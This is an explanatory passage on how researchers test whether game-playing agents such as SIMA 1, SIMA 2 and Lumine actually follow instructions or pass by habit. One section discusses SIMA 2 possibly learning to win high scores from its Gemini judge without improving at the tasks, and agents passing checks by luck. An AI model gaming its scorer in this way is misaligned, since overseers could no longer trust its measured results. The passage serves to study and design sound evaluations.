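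Where an attempt fails can also be informative. One of the policies that Myers and colleagues tested could start the task but often stopped after putting a single item in the bowl, although the command asked for all of them. The agent with four boxes also began with familiar moves and failed once it had created an unfamiliar arrangement. By contrast, the copies of the transformer that moved right from the starting place failed at the first step. They could move up, and they could reach the goal from other places, but they had not learned that reaching it from there began with moving up.

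A tester can check whether the new combination is the problem by giving the parts as separate commands, as Lifshitz and colleagues did with STEVE-1. An agent that goes from A to B when told to, and then from B to E, can make the necessary movements and understands both goals. Its failure on the direct command must come from not knowing how the parts fit together. If it also fails at one of the parts, the new combination may not be the problem.

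## SIMA 1: testing whether the instruction drives the behaviour

A program can check every answer in gSCAN, whose world contains only a few coloured shapes. Commercial video games can put hundreds of objects on the screen, and they keep no record of whether the player did what somebody asked. Abi Raad and colleagues built an agent for such games at DeepMind in 2024, and they had to find ways to tell whether it was following instructions or just playing sensibly. They called it SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. (DeepMind has called it SIMA 1 since introducing a successor in 2025.)

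One network plays all of SIMA's games. These include No Man's Sky, where players explore planets and mine them for resources, and Goat Simulator 3, where the player is a goat that causes havoc. The network also acts in research environments such as Playhouse, a simulated house. It receives the image on the screen and an instruction in ordinary English, and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the score or the positions of objects. The games don't pause while it computes, so the researchers trained it to predict actions slightly ahead of the images it sees.

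SIMA learned by behavioural cloning, mostly from instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map". For a longer task, a user has to give several instructions in turn. SIMA interprets images with the help of two pretrained models, one that matches pictures with text and one that predicts how a video will continue. The part that reads the instruction started from random weights. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind's report on the successor, this limited SIMA 1 to the vocabulary of its training recordings.

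### Words written before and after the action

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes two ways people produced these recordings. Some played freely, then watched what they had done and wrote instructions that would have led to it. This is hindsight relabelling with the player as the labeller. Others worked in pairs. One person, whom DeepMind calls the setter, watched the screen and gave instructions while the other, the solver, played.

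The instruction causes the action only in the paired recordings. Suppose a player in Valheim, a Viking survival game, is standing with an axe between a tree and a lake. A free player chops down the tree because they want wood, and later writes "chop down the tree". They would still have chopped it down if they had later written "walk to the lake" by mistake. But if a setter says "walk to the lake", the solver walks there instead of chopping down the tree.

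Descriptions written afterwards can still be accurate and useful, and both AMAGO and STEVE-1 learned to follow instructions from relabelled runs. But a network learns less from such descriptions when free players nearly always do the same thing in the same place. If 95 of 100 players chop the tree and the others walk to the lake, a network that ignores the text can predict the right activity 95% of the time. *APT* (2026), a paper on robot policies, shows that ignoring the text raises the lowest loss a policy can reach by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction once the view is known. In the example, that uncertainty is about 0.29 bits. If a setter asks for the tree and the lake equally often, it is 1 bit, so ignoring the text can raise the loss by more than three times as much.

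Giving the instruction first does not fully solve the problem, because setters see the scene too and may ask for the obvious thing. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes an earlier DeepMind project that made this less likely. In a simulated playroom, each setter received a randomly chosen prompt, for example to have the other player fetch something and to refer to objects by colour. The setter then looked round the room and made up an instruction to fit. Pairs of people recorded 610,608 episodes this way, with 320,144 different instructions.

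Even when the instruction came first, agents trained by behavioural cloning did not always learn what the words meant. In a smaller experiment, the playroom team trained agents on about 40,000 recordings of people successfully following requests to put a particular object on a bed. The agent trained by cloning alone learned to put objects on the bed, but its score suggested that it picked them at random. An agent also trained to match text to what was in view did better.

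Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, tested a way to improve training data whose instructions are written after the recording. They trained a wheeled robot on old navigation recordings, using instructions that a vision-language model had written in hindsight. The robot moved competently but largely ignored its instructions. The researchers then had the vision-language model suggest other instructions that the robot could have followed from the same spot, such as going left to a door where the recording showed a right turn, and a simpler policy supplied the matching movements. Adding these examples roughly doubled the success rate.

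Inaccurate labels may have caused some of the original problem, since human judges found only about 60% of the hindsight instructions accurate. But the added instructions were only about 70% accurate, so better labels alone probably don't explain the improvement. The robot also benefited from new examples that paired the same view with different instructions and movements, which is what a good setter provides.

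SIMA learned from both kinds of recording. Abi Raad and colleagues did not compare agents trained on each kind separately, so their results can't show how much the paired recordings contributed.

### The carrot on the cutting board

An agent that has learned to act from the scene alone can still appear to follow instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a test with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. If the instruction is to cut the carrot on the board, the objects make the task obvious, so an agent could ignore the instruction and still get a perfect score, with an instruction effect of zero.

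The researchers found that the network's accuracy at predicting recorded actions correlated at most weakly with how well their agents performed, except on the most basic skills. They therefore had to test the agents by running them, and they designed the tests so that an agent couldn't pass on habit alone.

The simplest precaution is to test several instructions from the same starting point. An agent that always cuts the carrot would score 100% if "cut the carrot" were the only instruction tested, but 25% if it were one of four different instructions.

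Many tests in the research environments also include distractors, which are objects other than the one in the instruction. If the agent interacts with a distractor, the episode ends in failure. With five objects to choose from, an agent that ignored its instruction would therefore pass about one time in five. Without this rule, it could pass every time by lifting each object in turn. Glossop and colleagues found that, when there were no distractors, a robot-arm policy trained on the extra instructions did about as well as the standard policy. When distractors were present, it succeeded twice as often, while the standard policy often wavered between two plausible targets, such as a pot and a cloth.

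In other tests, the agent gets a second, different instruction before it has finished the first. It has to stop what it is doing even though nothing in the scene prompts it to. An agent might read its first instruction correctly and then carry on out of habit, which a test with a single instruction would not reveal.

Commercial games rarely give a program enough information to judge success. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, software can read on-screen messages, such as the one that appears when the player collects wood. But that message appears whether or not anyone asked for wood, and players collect wood all the time. For many other tasks, people who had played the game for at least 16 hours judged recordings of the agent, typically with five judges per video. They had to mark an episode as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then carried out the instruction.

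Under this rule, an agent fails if it runs through its usual activities until it happens to do the right one. It also fails if it understood the instruction but took a detour, so the scores underestimate what SIMA can eventually do on command. Scores depend heavily on such rules. *SIMA 2* reports that SIMA 1's success rates fell when DeepMind later made its tests harder.

The full set had 1,485 tasks in seven environments. SIMA did better in Playhouse and WorldLab, both fairly simple research environments, than in the commercial games. Combat, tool use and building were among its weaker skills. The published results are grouped by environment and by skill, so they don't show separately how SIMA did on the tests with distractors or a change of instruction.

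### The agent without language

To check whether an agent could pass these tests by habit alone, Abi Raad and colleagues trained another agent that received no instructions in training or in the tests. Google DeepMind describes its behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. All of its skills are spontaneous, so it passes a test only when the task happens to match what it would have done anyway.

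The researchers compared both agents with experienced players on an additional set of tasks in No Man's Sky, ranging from "walk forward" to using a special visor to identify new animals. SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, the agent without language 11%, and the human players 60%. The judges did not know that some recordings showed people. Strict marking explains some of the human failures. For example, one player who was supposed to recharge a mining beam first opened their starship's menu.

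SIMA scored 34% and the agent without language scored 11%, a difference of 23 percentage points. Experienced players scored 49 points higher than the same agent, so SIMA closed 23/49, or about 47%, of the gap between playing by habit and following instructions as well as an experienced player.

The 11% scored by the agent without language is useful mainly because it shows how often the tests can be passed without instructions. If that agent had scored 30%, SIMA's 34% would be very weak evidence that SIMA follows instructions. At 11%, habits can explain success on at most a modest share of the tasks, and the obvious explanation for SIMA's higher score is that it used the text. The agent without language also did significantly worse than SIMA in all seven environments of the main evaluation.

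However, the 23-point difference compares two networks with different training, so it does not measure SIMA's instruction effect. Text may have helped SIMA to learn skills as well as to choose between them. Abi Raad and colleagues cite experiments in which learning language helped agents with tasks that did not require it. For instance, a recording paired with the words "mine carbon" gives the network a clue about which part of a crowded image matters. SIMA might therefore aim a mining beam better than the agent without language whatever the user types, which could account for some of the 23 points. SIMA's habits may also differ from those of the other agent, which the researchers trained only once.

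### Removing the instruction or replacing it

A tester could keep the same network and delete the instruction, though this has its own problem. Fang and colleagues did this with three robot models on the standard LIBERO tasks. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, while π0.5's fell less, from 96.9% to 51.7%. Going by these figures, π0 depends heavily on its instructions and has weak habits.

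Other results by Fang and colleagues contradict this. On LIBERO's longer tasks, π0 succeeded 15.6% of the time with no instruction. When they gave it a different long task in LIBERO scenes, it carried out the original training task in 63.1% of attempts. The sets of tasks are not identical, but the gap is large. Removing the instruction seems to have hidden a strong habit of carrying out the training task by disrupting the model, perhaps because it had always had an instruction in training. Giving a different instruction is therefore a better control than giving none.

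Fang and colleagues also support training a separate model without language, as the SIMA team did, because they think it gives a cleaner estimate of what the view alone suggests. When they used such a model for a form of guidance, π0.5's success rate on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Using π0.5 itself with the instruction removed raised it only to 16.8%. This supports using the agent without language to find out how many of SIMA's tests can be passed by habit, but not as a substitute for testing SIMA with a different instruction.

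Measuring how much the instruction changes SIMA's own behaviour would require no further training. If SIMA has played from the same saved game under "mine oxygen" and under "recharge the mining beam", the judges could get the missing rate by rewatching the oxygen recordings and counting how often SIMA recharged the beam without being told to.

### Evidence from guidance

Abi Raad and colleagues also tested the same SIMA agent with and without classifier-free guidance, which it uses in the same way as STEVE-1. They ran this test in Playhouse, WorldLab and Construction Lab, where the agent builds things from connecting blocks. Without guidance, SIMA did noticeably worse, though still significantly better than the agent without language.

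Guidance can only strengthen an influence the instruction already has, so SIMA's better results with guidance suggest that the instruction was mostly pushing its actions in the right direction. The weights were the same with and without guidance, so better skills from training with text can't explain this gain, though they might explain part of the 23 points. The gain also suggests that SIMA's behavioural prior was strong enough to outweigh some instructions when guidance was off. The test doesn't measure the size of the instruction's effect, and it didn't cover any commercial games.

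### What training on many games added

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a specialist agent for each environment, using only recordings from that environment. SIMA performed 67% better than the specialists on average, and significantly better in all seven environments. The 67% is relative, so if a specialist completed 30% of its tasks, an agent that did 67% better would complete about 50%. SIMA also trained on more recordings than any specialist, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of more varied data from the benefit of more data.

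Pretraining on internet data helped too. When the researchers replaced the two pretrained vision models with one that started from random weights, performance fell substantially overall, although the difference was not statistically significant in every environment.

The table gives the approximate averages that Google DeepMind published, with the specialists' performance set to 100%.

| Agent | Trained on the game in the test | Trained on other environments | Received instructions | Relative performance |
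|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Yes | No | Yes | 100% |
| SIMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 165% |
| Agent with this game left out | No | Yes | Yes | About 90% |
| Agent without language | Yes | Yes | No | Just above 30% |

The last two rows compare an agent that had learned to follow instructions but had never acted in the game with one that had learned the game but had never received an instruction. The first did about three times as well on average and was ahead in almost every environment. On these tests, experience with instructions helped more than experience with the game.

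### A game left out of training

For the third row, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a series of separate agents, each on all the environments but one, and tested each agent on the environment left out. The skills that carried over were mostly ones that look and work much the same in many games. The agents could follow instructions like "go down the hill", and could sometimes grab an object identified by its colour, since colours look the same in every game and most games use the left mouse button to grab things. They did much worse on skills specific to the new game.

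The specialists were good at interactions peculiar to their own game and weaker at common skills such as navigation, which the other agents had practised in many environments. Two agents could have similar averages while passing quite different tasks, so an average of 90% does not mean that the other agents could do 90% of what a specialist could.

WorldLab's results raise the average somewhat. Many of its tests involve general skills such as recognising colours, and it runs on the same underlying software as the other research environments. The WorldLab specialist may also have been a weak baseline, because some of its recordings came from older versions of the environment.

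Some of the left-out games were also not entirely new to these agents. They all used the same pretrained vision models as SIMA, which the researchers had already tuned on images from those games. Goat Simulator 3 is the cleanest test because its images were not used in that tuning, and there the agent did about as well as the specialist. But the researchers had relatively few recordings of Goat Simulator 3, so its specialist was probably easier to match.

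A new game also has its own names for things. In Satisfactory, a game about building factories on an alien planet, one of the test instructions is "go to the HUB terminal". An agent trained without Satisfactory would know how to walk up to things, but if no other game has a HUB terminal, it would not have learned what the words mean and could fail the task for that reason alone.

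## SIMA 2: unfamiliar instructions and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2, the successor to SIMA 1, starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Gemini had already learned what most words mean and what many games look like before it was trained on game recordings. This let DeepMind test whether broad knowledge of language helps an agent carry out requests and play games that its gameplay training never covered.

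### Three kinds of training

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model. It receives the instruction, recent images of the screen and its own earlier text, and responds with more text. A program turns some of this text into key presses and mouse movements. The rest is either dialogue, which the user sees, or reasoning, which the model can use in later steps.

According to DeepMind's *SIMA 2*, most of the training data is human play of the same two kinds as before, with the instruction either given before the action or written after it. The team mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so the model would keep its other abilities. Because players do not write down their reasoning as they play, the team also had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit a fairly small number of good recordings. Some of these examples include steps where the player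 does nothing, to teach the agent to stay still once it has finished.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program to check the result. Contractors started from random points in a game, explored nearby and suggested several tasks achievable from there. Having several instructions for the same state probably made the agent depend more on language. The team also ran its checking programs over the human recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something, and turned each into a task starting from a nearby state.

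Training on games reduced the model's general ability. After all three kinds of training, it scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions, as a share of the original scores. DeepMind calls the losses in mathematics and science modest.

### From an unfamiliar request to a familiar one

In one demonstration, a user tells SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato". The agent writes in its reasoning that this means the red house down the street on the right, tells the user it is on its way, and walks there. It can do this even if the recordings it was trained on contain nothing about tomatoes, as long as it learned from them to walk to a red house.

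The probability of an action then has two parts:

p(a | o, ℓ) = Σ p(r | o, ℓ) p(a | o, ℓ, r)

where o is what the agent has seen, ℓ is the instruction, r is a possible piece of reasoning and a is the action. The first factor draws mainly on what Gemini knew before it trained on games, and the second on what it learned from playing them. Suppose the agent identifies the right house 90% of the time and then reaches it 80% of the time. It will carry out the tomato instruction about 72% of the time, even if it has never received one like it. STEVE-1's translator had a similar role, but it produced a list of numbers that nobody could read.

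The agent's readable reasoning may not cause its actions. The actions can also depend directly on the instruction, and an agent might write one thing and do another. A tester could check by changing "red" to "blue" in the reasoning and seeing which house the agent walks to. DeepMind does not report such a test, or a comparison with the reasoning switched off.

SIMA 2 also carried out instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. It responded to emojis of an axe and a tree by chopping down a tree, and it could follow a sketch drawn on an image of the game. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, and the agent walked over, read the label on the screen and replied that they were plants containing carbon.

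These are selected demonstrations, and DeepMind gives no success rates for them. Some are also better evidence than others that the instruction affected what the agent did. Many game-playing agents chop trees without being asked, so the emojis may have had little effect. SIMA 2 also followed an instruction to go up to the second floor, turn left into the room with a tentacle and fetch a virtual-reality headset from the end of the hall, which an agent is much less likely to do by accident.

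In the most telling demonstration, Gemini Pro watched the game and sent instructions to SIMA 2, which did the playing. The user first told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction. When the user said "go right", it went left, and when told to equip the item with the lowest key number, it equipped the one with the highest. The agent would hardly do this out of habit, but Gemini Pro worked out each opposite, so SIMA 2 only needed to follow ordinary commands.

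### Scoring that rejects lucky passes

Many of SIMA's tests detect success from text on the screen. If the task is to open a particular menu, an agent that clicks through every menu will pass as soon as the right one appears. For SIMA 2, DeepMind made three changes to its automatic tests:

- Where it makes sense, the text has to stay on the screen for several seconds.
- In some tasks, the agent fails if it performs too many actions after completing the task.
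- Many more tests consist of several instructions, each of which the agent receives only after carrying out the one before. It has to complete them all.

An agent that clicks through the menus will usually fail the first two requirements because it doesn't stop at the right menu. To stop there, it needs to recognise that it has done what the user wanted, as XLand's agent seemed to do when it left its cubes alone.

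Chains of instructions are even harder to pass by luck. Suppose one agent's habits happen to satisfy 20% of single instructions, while another agent follows 80% of them. If the steps are independent, the first agent will complete 0.8% of three-instruction chains and the second will complete 51%, so the ratio between their success rates grows from 4 to 64.

The new rules can still credit SIMA 2 with following an instruction when it did not. Its training taught it to stay still after completing a task, and it might have learned to stop after any event that looks like an achievement. If so, it could pass "gather wood" by gathering wood spontaneously and stopping when it sees the achievement message.

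### Twice SIMA 1's success rate

On these tests, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the games and research environments it had trained on. The result was similar whether people or programs judged the attempts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players.

The human players had experience with each game but often ran out of time, since some tasks allowed as little as three seconds. They did better when DeepMind removed the limit. SIMA 2 came close to them at interacting with things and moving objects, but was weaker at gathering resources and combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the deer if it gets away.

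*SIMA 2* reports no tests of an agent without language, or of the same agent under a different instruction, in either its main results or its three appendices. The first appendix lists the categories of skill, the second describes more demonstrations with Gemini Pro, and the third gives more detail about how the agent practised in a new game. The instruction effect is therefore unknown for all of SIMA 2's skills.

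SIMA 1's score of 31% gives a rough idea of how much of SIMA 2's 65% habit could explain. SIMA 1's score includes tasks it passed by following instructions as well as any it passed by habit, and the version without language had done significantly worse on the earlier tests. So if SIMA 2 had the same habits and carried them out equally well, habit would probably account for less than half of its score. But SIMA 2 is a more capable player, and an agent that gathers wood more efficiently will also pass more "gather wood" tests without reading the instructions.

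The doubling also has several possible causes, because DeepMind changed the underlying model, expanded the data and added reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have improved the agent's understanding of instructions, its ability to carry them out, or both.

### Knowing the words without having the skill

DeepMind also ran its automatic tests on Gemini models that had not been trained on SIMA's recordings. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even though the researchers had worked hard on prompts to get usable actions from them. Both models could explain what "pick up the sticks" means, but they rarely carried out instructions in the games. VPT had nearly the opposite problem, since it could play but had no way to receive a command.

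Part of the failure may come from the format, because a model that can identify where to go can still fail if it has never expressed a camera turn as a mouse movement. DeepMind concludes that training on language and images at the current scale does not produce skilled action in such worlds, and that this skill needs specific training.

That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2025, but newer ones do far better on at least one set of game tasks. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.9% on OpenHA's Minecraft tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol 74.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 82.7%, compared with 54.6% for CrossHA. Liu and colleagues did not train these general models on gameplay, though the companies that made them may have.

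The two sets of tests are too different to compare directly. DeepMind's tests cover ten environments, some of them fairly obscure, while people have written about Minecraft and filmed it more than almost any other game. Gemini 4 Argon might still do badly at, say, operating a digger in Hydroneer. But we can no longer assume that a general model has to train on recordings of play before it can carry out commands in a game.

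### Two games left out of training

DeepMind kept two games, Minecraft and ASKA, out of SIMA 2's gameplay training and measured its success in them. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 starting situations. Gemini, the model underlying SIMA 2, must have learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet. DeepMind chose ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024, because it was recent enough to be new to Gemini as well.

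SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 had some success with 26 of the 50 kinds of task, including collecting coal and fighting zombies, while SIMA 1 had some success with only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. When told to find a campfire, it failed to recognise one in the new game's style. SIMA 2 looked around, described something in the distance as a possible campfire, walked up to it and reported that it had found one.

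The figure of 26 shows the range of things SIMA 2 can do, but not how reliably it does them. With 15 starting situations per task, an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Some of the tasks also come up in ordinary play. Minecraft's zombies attack the player, for instance, so an agent may fight one regardless of its instruction.

For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. They received written notes on the controls and basic rules, and only their first attempts counted, because people learn a new game within two or three tasks. They succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 of the ASKA tasks. DeepMind describes SIMA 2 as approaching the level of such players but warns against reading too much into the comparison. The people often failed because they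 ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly. A person who needed ten more seconds had still understood the request, so people and agents with similar scores could differ greatly in how well they follow instructions.

SIMA 2 also played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game about cleaning up a planet, while a person told it what to do at each stage. The player removes slime with a handheld suction device, a tool that none of the training games contain. The game displayed the words "absorb" and "hold", and the agent worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. It can therefore learn some of a new game's names and controls by reading the screen.

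DeepMind's final test of this kind used Genie 3, a model that generates a realistic-looking world from text or an image and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 could walk to landmarks in streets and natural settings, though its gameplay training had included only video games and research environments. As with The Gunk, DeepMind describes what happened but gives no success rates.

### Practising without human recordings

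An agent that has some success in a new game can improve by practising, provided that something supplies the tasks and judges the results. DeepMind used Gemini for both. One Gemini model suggests a task that SIMA 2 could probably complete in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored runs, and the process repeats. Unlike in hindsight relabelling, each run keeps its original instruction.

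The researchers first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks, putting out a campfire or opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. The skills it learned included finding a rain collector and putting out a fire.

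Next, they let Gemini choose the tasks, directing it towards skills that help a player to progress. The task-setting model also had access to the agent's scores, so it could set tasks that targeted weaknesses. SIMA 2 was weak at crafting because ASKA's crafting menu is very different from those in the training games, but it eventually learned to use the menu. A person then guided the agent through the early stages of the game, one instruction at a time. Within an hour it had built a shelter, much further than SIMA 2 got without the practice.

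In Genie 3, the agent practised in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom. In its announcement of *SIMA 2*, DeepMind says that the runs collected during practice can help train the next version of the agent.

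Genie 4 has since replaced Genie 3. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for about twice as long, possibly around two minutes, and that DeepMind sees training agents as one of its uses. An agent could practise short tasks in two minutes, such as walking to a mushroom, but not long ones such as building a village.

### When the judge is also a Gemini model

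Gemini scored both SIMA 2's practice attempts and its subsequent progress, so the agent may have learned to get high scores from Gemini without getting much better at the tasks. How serious this is depends on the kind of mistake Gemini makes. Suppose it passes every real success but also one failure in ten at random. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, Gemini passes 20 real successes and 8 failures out of 100 attempts, so 29% of the attempts it passes are failures. Once the agent succeeds 80% of the time, only about 2% are. Random mistakes therefore slow learning at first but matter less as the agent improves.

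Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If Gemini always mistakes a certain barrel for a rain collector, the agent gets high scores for walking to the barrel, and further training strengthens the mistake. Flamingo made this sort of error when it identified rendered carrots as toy food. SIMA 2 is also a Gemini model, so it may well misidentify the same objects as the Gemini model that scores it.

As a precaution, DeepMind adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of runs, though only on a small set. The penalty for unnecessary actions also makes it harder to get a high score by trying everything. But the penalty complicates the comparison with experienced players, because an agent could outscore them by wandering less, without completing more tasks.

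The shelter is better evidence than the scores because ASKA's own rules, not Gemini's judgement, determine whether a player can build one. A few successful steps in one game do not show that all the scores were right, but they do show that the agent learned something real from practice.

DeepMind could have tested this more broadly. It already had automatic tests for ASKA that read the on-screen text without relying on Gemini's judgment, and had used them to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1. *SIMA 2* does not report how the agent performed on those tests after practice. In Genie 3 there is no independent check, because the generated world keeps no record of whether the agent has found the mushroom.

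### Limits that DeepMind acknowledges

SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks, especially those that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because a longer record of the game would slow its responses. DeepMind also lists two other unsolved problems, precise control of the mouse and keyboard and understanding complicated 3D scenes. The company released SIMA 2 only to a small group of academics and game developers.

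In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's current game-playing agent in *From Atari to EVE Online*. The company's next research project uses an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which plans can take months. It will focus on memory, learning new skills without losing old ones, and planning far ahead, which covers two of the weaknesses DeepMind had already acknowledged in SIMA 2.

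### Lumine: adding instructions to an agent with strong habits

*Lumine* (2025), by ByteDance's research group Seed, describes a similar agent for the role-playing game Genshin Impact. ByteDance added instructions only after the agent had learned to play, and tested it before and after adding them. This makes Lumine especially useful for studying the gap between spontaneous and commanded skills.

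The agent first trained on 1,731 hours of human play, nearly all of it without instructions. The base model picked up objects, talked to characters and fought enemies without being told to, but had difficulty stopping what it was doing to go to a particular place. ByteDance calls this "behavioral inertia", which is in effect a strong behavioural prior.

The next stage used 200 hours of play with instructions. A small model sorted the recordings into 38 kinds of activity, and the team looked for moments when the player switched from one to another. GPT-4.1 then wrote instructions for the roughly four seconds around each switch. The player's earlier actions are a poor guide to what comes next at these moments, so the text is more useful to the network.

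On simple tasks, the instructed version succeeded more than 80% of the time in each of four categories, a relative gain of 61% over the base model. The base model must therefore have averaged between about 50% and 62%, with hardly any training on instructions. The targets in these tasks are in plain view from the start, and an agent that habitually picks things up will often pick up the right one. The largest gain was in fighting, where the instructed version succeeded twice as often as the base model. After a battle, the instructed version would look for the treasure chest it had been told to open, whereas the base model tended to walk on.

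Learned habits could also interfere with following instructions. A version trained only on the instructed recordings did worse overall but was slightly better at talking to characters. ByteDance suggests that the base model had learned to walk past them because players in the recordings often do.

The instruction's wording made a large difference, as it had with STEVE-1. The table paraphrases four pairs of instructions, given from the same starting point. An Anemoculus is a glowing object that players collect.

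| Short instruction | Success | Detailed instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect iron ore | 40% | Hit the iron chunk and pick up what falls | 100% |
| Collect the Anemoculus in the air | 20% | Climb the pillar on the right, then collect it from the top | 100% |
| Open the chest behind the wind barrier | 40% | Use the wind seeds to create an air current, go in, then open it | 80% |
| Collect the Anemoculus on the water | 0% | Switch to Kaeya and keep freezing the water to reach it | 20% |

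ByteDance normally ran each task five times, so a change from 40% to 80% is only two more successes. The first two rows are more convincing. The agent evidently had the skills to climb the pillar and break the iron, but often didn't use them when given the short instruction.

In a third stage, ByteDance trained the agent on 15 hours of play for which people had written out the player's reasoning. This version, in effect, writes its own detailed instructions. When told only to complete the main story, it succeeded in 93.4% of its attempts at the five parts of the first chapter. The version without reasoning succeeded in 66.8%, and enemies and puzzles often distracted it from the story.

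About 9% of the agent's reasoning contained an error, such as believing a goal was already complete, and the agent sometimes did something other than what it had written. It also rarely used the game's fast-travel points and went long distances on foot instead. It used them correctly a few times, so ByteDance thinks it has the ability but doesn't use it at the right moments because the 15 hours of reasoning contained too few examples.

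Lumine then played other games without further training. In Wuthering Waves, which has similar controls, it finished the first two missions in 107 minutes, compared with 101 for people new to the game. The first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail took it 7 hours, compared with 4.7 for new players. In Star Rail, it kept trying to jump across gaps, which is possible in Genshin Impact but not in Star Rail. These results show that many of its skills carry over. They are weaker evidence that it follows commands, because both games mark the next destination on the screen and the agent strongly tends to follow such markers.

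### Game-playing agents and tests from 2026

*NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its success rate on unseen games was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. NitroGen turns images into actions without written instructions, so this result measures how well it plays new games, not how well it follows commands in them.

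Some new tests deliberately omit instructions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the abstract games of ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions in ordinary language, so they test whether an agent can discover unfamiliar rules. A high score on them is impressive but does not measure the instruction effect. *GameWorld* (2026) provides a common benchmark, with results a program can verify, for the growing variety of game-playing agents, which includes SIMA 2, Lumine and NitroGen. Until such agents take the same tests, their published success rates are hard to compare.

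Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the games company Roblox, designed their training data so that the agent has to read the instruction. A language model writes small games, each with a program that plays it well by reading positions directly from the game's code. The agent, Script2Play, learns from recordings of these programs but sees only the screen and the instruction. Each game includes pairs of tasks with identical scenes but different goals, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones.

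Before using a game, the researchers check that a player who does nothing, holds down one key or presses keys at random rarely succeeds. They also have the expert program pursue the wrong target in each pair, and reject the game if this often counts as success. XLand's task selection lacked this stricter check.

Script2Play has four billion parameters and was trained on 150 hours of these recordings, 27 of them from Minecraft. It averaged 69.6% on OpenHA's Minecraft tasks, ahead of the 64.5% for Game-TARS, an agent trained on about 22,000 hours of gameplay. It also played five Unreal Engine 5 games that were not in its gameplay training. It averaged 0.640 on these, compared with 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.361 for the best agent trained on human play.

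The paired tasks may have contributed to these results, but so may the recordings, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the expert program succeeded. Retraining the agent with one task from each pair removed, but the same total hours of play, would help separate the two effects. A tester could also use the pairs to measure the finished agent's instruction effect.
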